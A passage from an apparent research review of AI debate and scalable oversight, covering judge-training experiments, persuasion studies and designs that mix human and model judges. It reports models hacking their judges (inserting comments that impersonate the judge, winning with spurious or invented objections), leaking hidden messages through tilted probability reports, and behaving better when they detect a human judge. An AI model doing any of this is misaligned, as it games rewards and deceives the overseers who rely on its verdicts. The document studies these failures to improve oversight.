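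The forecaster still only predicts what will convince someone, and Hubinger accepts that the process could settle on a falsehood if false arguments are more convincing than true ones. Critics also objected that the person has to read every argument that matters, whereas a debate follows a single path through a much larger set of possible arguments. Hubinger replied that a trader could cite the forecaster's answers to smaller questions, so the person would only have to check the last step. The critics doubted that people should rely on answers they can't verify. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and again favours agents that can't see what came before.

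### What models learned from silent judges

The published training experiments reward models at the end, and their judges say nothing while the models write. In the self-play experiment on the reading test, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent during training. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had at the start.

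Consultants trained on the same material became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. By the end of training, 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. The researchers then showed the debaters' and consultants' arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that without an opponent the model had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

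In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues set out to measure *judge hacking*, which means winning verdicts through a judge's errors. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. In the comparison runs, it read each solution without any criticism.

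In those runs, rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model began to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 percent mark. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is modest. It matters less than accuracy holding steady after the peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

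This result depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training.

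In another test, the researchers trained the critic with rewards based on the answer key. It readily learned to recognise wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A judge that stated its doubts during the debate might have helped the critic find a convincing explanation sooner, but it might also have helped a critic defending a false objection.

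*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) studied training without an opponent. Two small models wrote answers to school mathematics problems, and a judge model scored each finished answer without seeing the solution. The study covered 12 pairings of model and judge. The table shows results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) over 150 training steps with four of the judges.

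| Judge | Correct answers, start to end | Answers the judge accepted, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |

Average accuracy rose by no more than four points in any of the 12 pairings. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, it gained 5.4 points, so the judge had been limiting that model's improvement. The smaller model didn't clearly improve under either reward.

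The deceptive answers often looked like ordinary mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. An opponent could have pointed out the error in a few words.

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang tested whether that difference in ability determines how quickly a judge is hacked. A judge about six times the size of its model took roughly 26 steps to fall to rejecting wrong answers half as often as at the start, while a judge five times the size of its model took about 90. If the difference in ability determined the speed, the first judge should have lasted at least as long, because its advantage was greater. How badly a judge was fooled by the end correlated with how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training,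 but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of that skill from the effect of the difference in ability. If the judge's own skill turns out to be what matters, developers should probably improve its verdicts before having it ask questions.

### Whether interaction gives debaters more to exploit

A silent judge gives a debater one piece of feedback per debate, and only during training. A judge who reports a credence gives feedback every round, and the debater can use it immediately by dropping an argument that failed and pressing one that worked. The debater can also influence the judge's next question, for example by hinting at a subject on which it has good quotations. If the judge can speak only twice, each question the debater draws toward its strongest points leaves the judge one fewer to ask about its weakest.

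*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. Others instead read a 200-word message on the same kind of issue.

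Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each shifted opinions by around ten percentage points. For GPT-4o, this was 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

These figures probably overstate what the exchange itself adds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read, so people who conversed also saw far more arguments. In the study, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained much of how persuasive it was. In a debate of fixed length, a silent judge reads as much as one who asks questions, which would remove much of this advantage.

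Another result from the study makes visible credences less worrying. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and trained others on personal details as well. Together, all forms of personalisation added only 0.43 points, and none added more than one point. Knowing someone's starting view seems to help a persuader very little. But a debater who sees a credence every round also learns which arguments worked, which it could not learn from a starting view alone.

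The study also shows what may happen when training rewards belief change at every turn. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener, then had the persuader generate at least 12 replies and send the one predicted to move the listener most. This setup resembles market making without a forecaster to anticipate rebuttals or an opponent to supply them. It raised the persuasiveness of open-weight models by 2.3 points. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

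Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so none of this shows that conversation favours the wrong side. Being more persuasive would help both sides in a debate, so the important question is whether it would help the liar more. Models have also improved since then, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result stated in its title.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, did use questions with right answers. They measured how much more reward a model would earn by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, out of a maximum of 2. When GPT-4o-mini judged a single expert's argument without asking questions, this advantage was 1.23. When it could question the expert, the advantage fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. In debates without questions, it was about 1.4. The researchers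 conclude that talking to the expert made the judge easier to manipulate.

The test used only 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model. Some of the drop may come from a difference in instructions, because the questioned experts were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and the others were not told this. The experts also had no opponent to contradict them.

### When the verdict is right but the debate still misleads

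A debater can also influence a judge without affecting the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the debater who argues that it is deserves to win. But that debater can choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then gives the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question the debate didn't cover.

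They analyse this in a protocol where one debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation and the other can challenge any report. The judge has to tolerate small errors, because honest estimates vary. A debater can therefore tilt every report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message, and still win about as often as before. The information this reveals grows in proportion to

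*T*Δ²

where *T* is the number of steps and Δ the size of the tilt, until there is nothing left to reveal. In the least sensitive calculations the theorem covers, the safe tilt is below 1/2,400. Leaving constants aside, it would take nearly six million steps for *T*Δ² to reach 1. The number suggests that a short debate conducted in probabilities would give away very little. A debate in words allows much more, since a debater can choose among many true quotations without straying from the truth at all.

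Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a steady tilt across many reports as well as a large error in one, which gives the judge more to check. Averaging over 100 steps catches tilts a tenth the size of those a single step would catch, and catching the largest tilts that used to be safe takes 256 steps. The remedy works against persistent tilts in one direction, but it doesn't keep other messages out of the transcript.

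The judge in this protocol never speaks to the debaters, so a judge's silence does not prevent this kind of influence. A judge who takes part could ask directly what caused the damage and hear both sides on it. But more rounds give a debater more chances to choose what the judge sees, and the debater would learn from a question about maintenance that the judge had begun to care about blame. The risk is greatest when someone will act on the transcript as well as the verdict, such as a council that closes the bridge and then decides whom to sue.

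### When a question exposes a bluff

A judge's questions can hurt a dishonest debater as well as help it. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the weakened judge believed a critic that invented quotations from the solution. If the judge had asked where the quoted line appeared, the critic would have had no good answer, and a developer who rewarded debaters based on the resulting verdict would have trained the critic to stop inventing quotations.

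The NYU experiment gives some support to this. Judges who questioned GPT-4 as a consultant were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges often worked out which answer the model had to defend by catching it in a clumsy lie or getting it to make a good case for the other side. When it was honest, they could never be quite sure. But human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 percent of the time under the same questioning. Training would tend to make a model like GPT-4 as good at lying as these human consultants.

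If the same judge model questions a debater in thousands of training debates, the debater can also learn which questions to expect and prepare for them, just as it can learn that the judge favors long critiques. Random questions would make this harder.

### Mixed designs

Several designs keep some benefits of questioning without having a person question the debaters directly. In one, a model asks the questions and a person reads the exchange and decides, as in the static consultancies that Khan and colleagues ran. This also makes training easier. The questions need to be useful but don't have to resemble a person's, so developers can choose the questioner by how accurately people judge after reading its debates. A second model can then learn to predict those people's verdicts, which is the same simpler task as modeling a silent judge. The debaters could still learn to steer the questioner,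 so it would need protection from them.

In a second design, people judge a random sample of the debates and a judge model handles the rest. Michael and colleagues think human supervision must continue because, as the debaters improve, a judge model trained on early debates will face arguments that were not in its training data. People could judge 200 of 20,000 debates in about 30 hours. If they agreed with the judge model on around 85 percent of those, the sample would give the rate of agreement to within five percentage points.

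Catching the start of judge hacking takes more verdicts, because the same 200 spread over ten stages of training leave only 20 per stage and a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Hacking can also begin very early. In Wang's study, the rate at which the weakest judge rejected wrong answers had halved after 19 steps, or about 1,200 answers, and a 1 percent sample would have included only 12 of those. It would make sense to sample heavily at first and less later. Some of the sampled questions should have known answers, because a trick that fools both the judge model and the person checking it won't lower their agreement.

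The sample of debates judged by people also has to look like the rest to the debaters. If people ask questions in the debates they judge and the judge model never does, a debater can recognise a human judge from the first question and behave better for the rest of that debate. To prevent this, either the people in the sample stay silent or a model asks questions in all the debates.

The remaining design lets the judge ask questions but hides the judge's credences from the debaters. Hiding them does little harm, though it removes the warning a debater would get when it has failed to get its point across. The judge's questions can still reveal which side it favors. For example, a judge who asks only one side for evidence probably doubts that side. Putting every question to both debaters would hide some of this, and a model could reword questions that reveal too much. The developer must also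 keep the credences out of the rewards until the debate is over, because a debater rewarded after every turn for moving the judge's credence will learn what moves it, even if it never sees the number.
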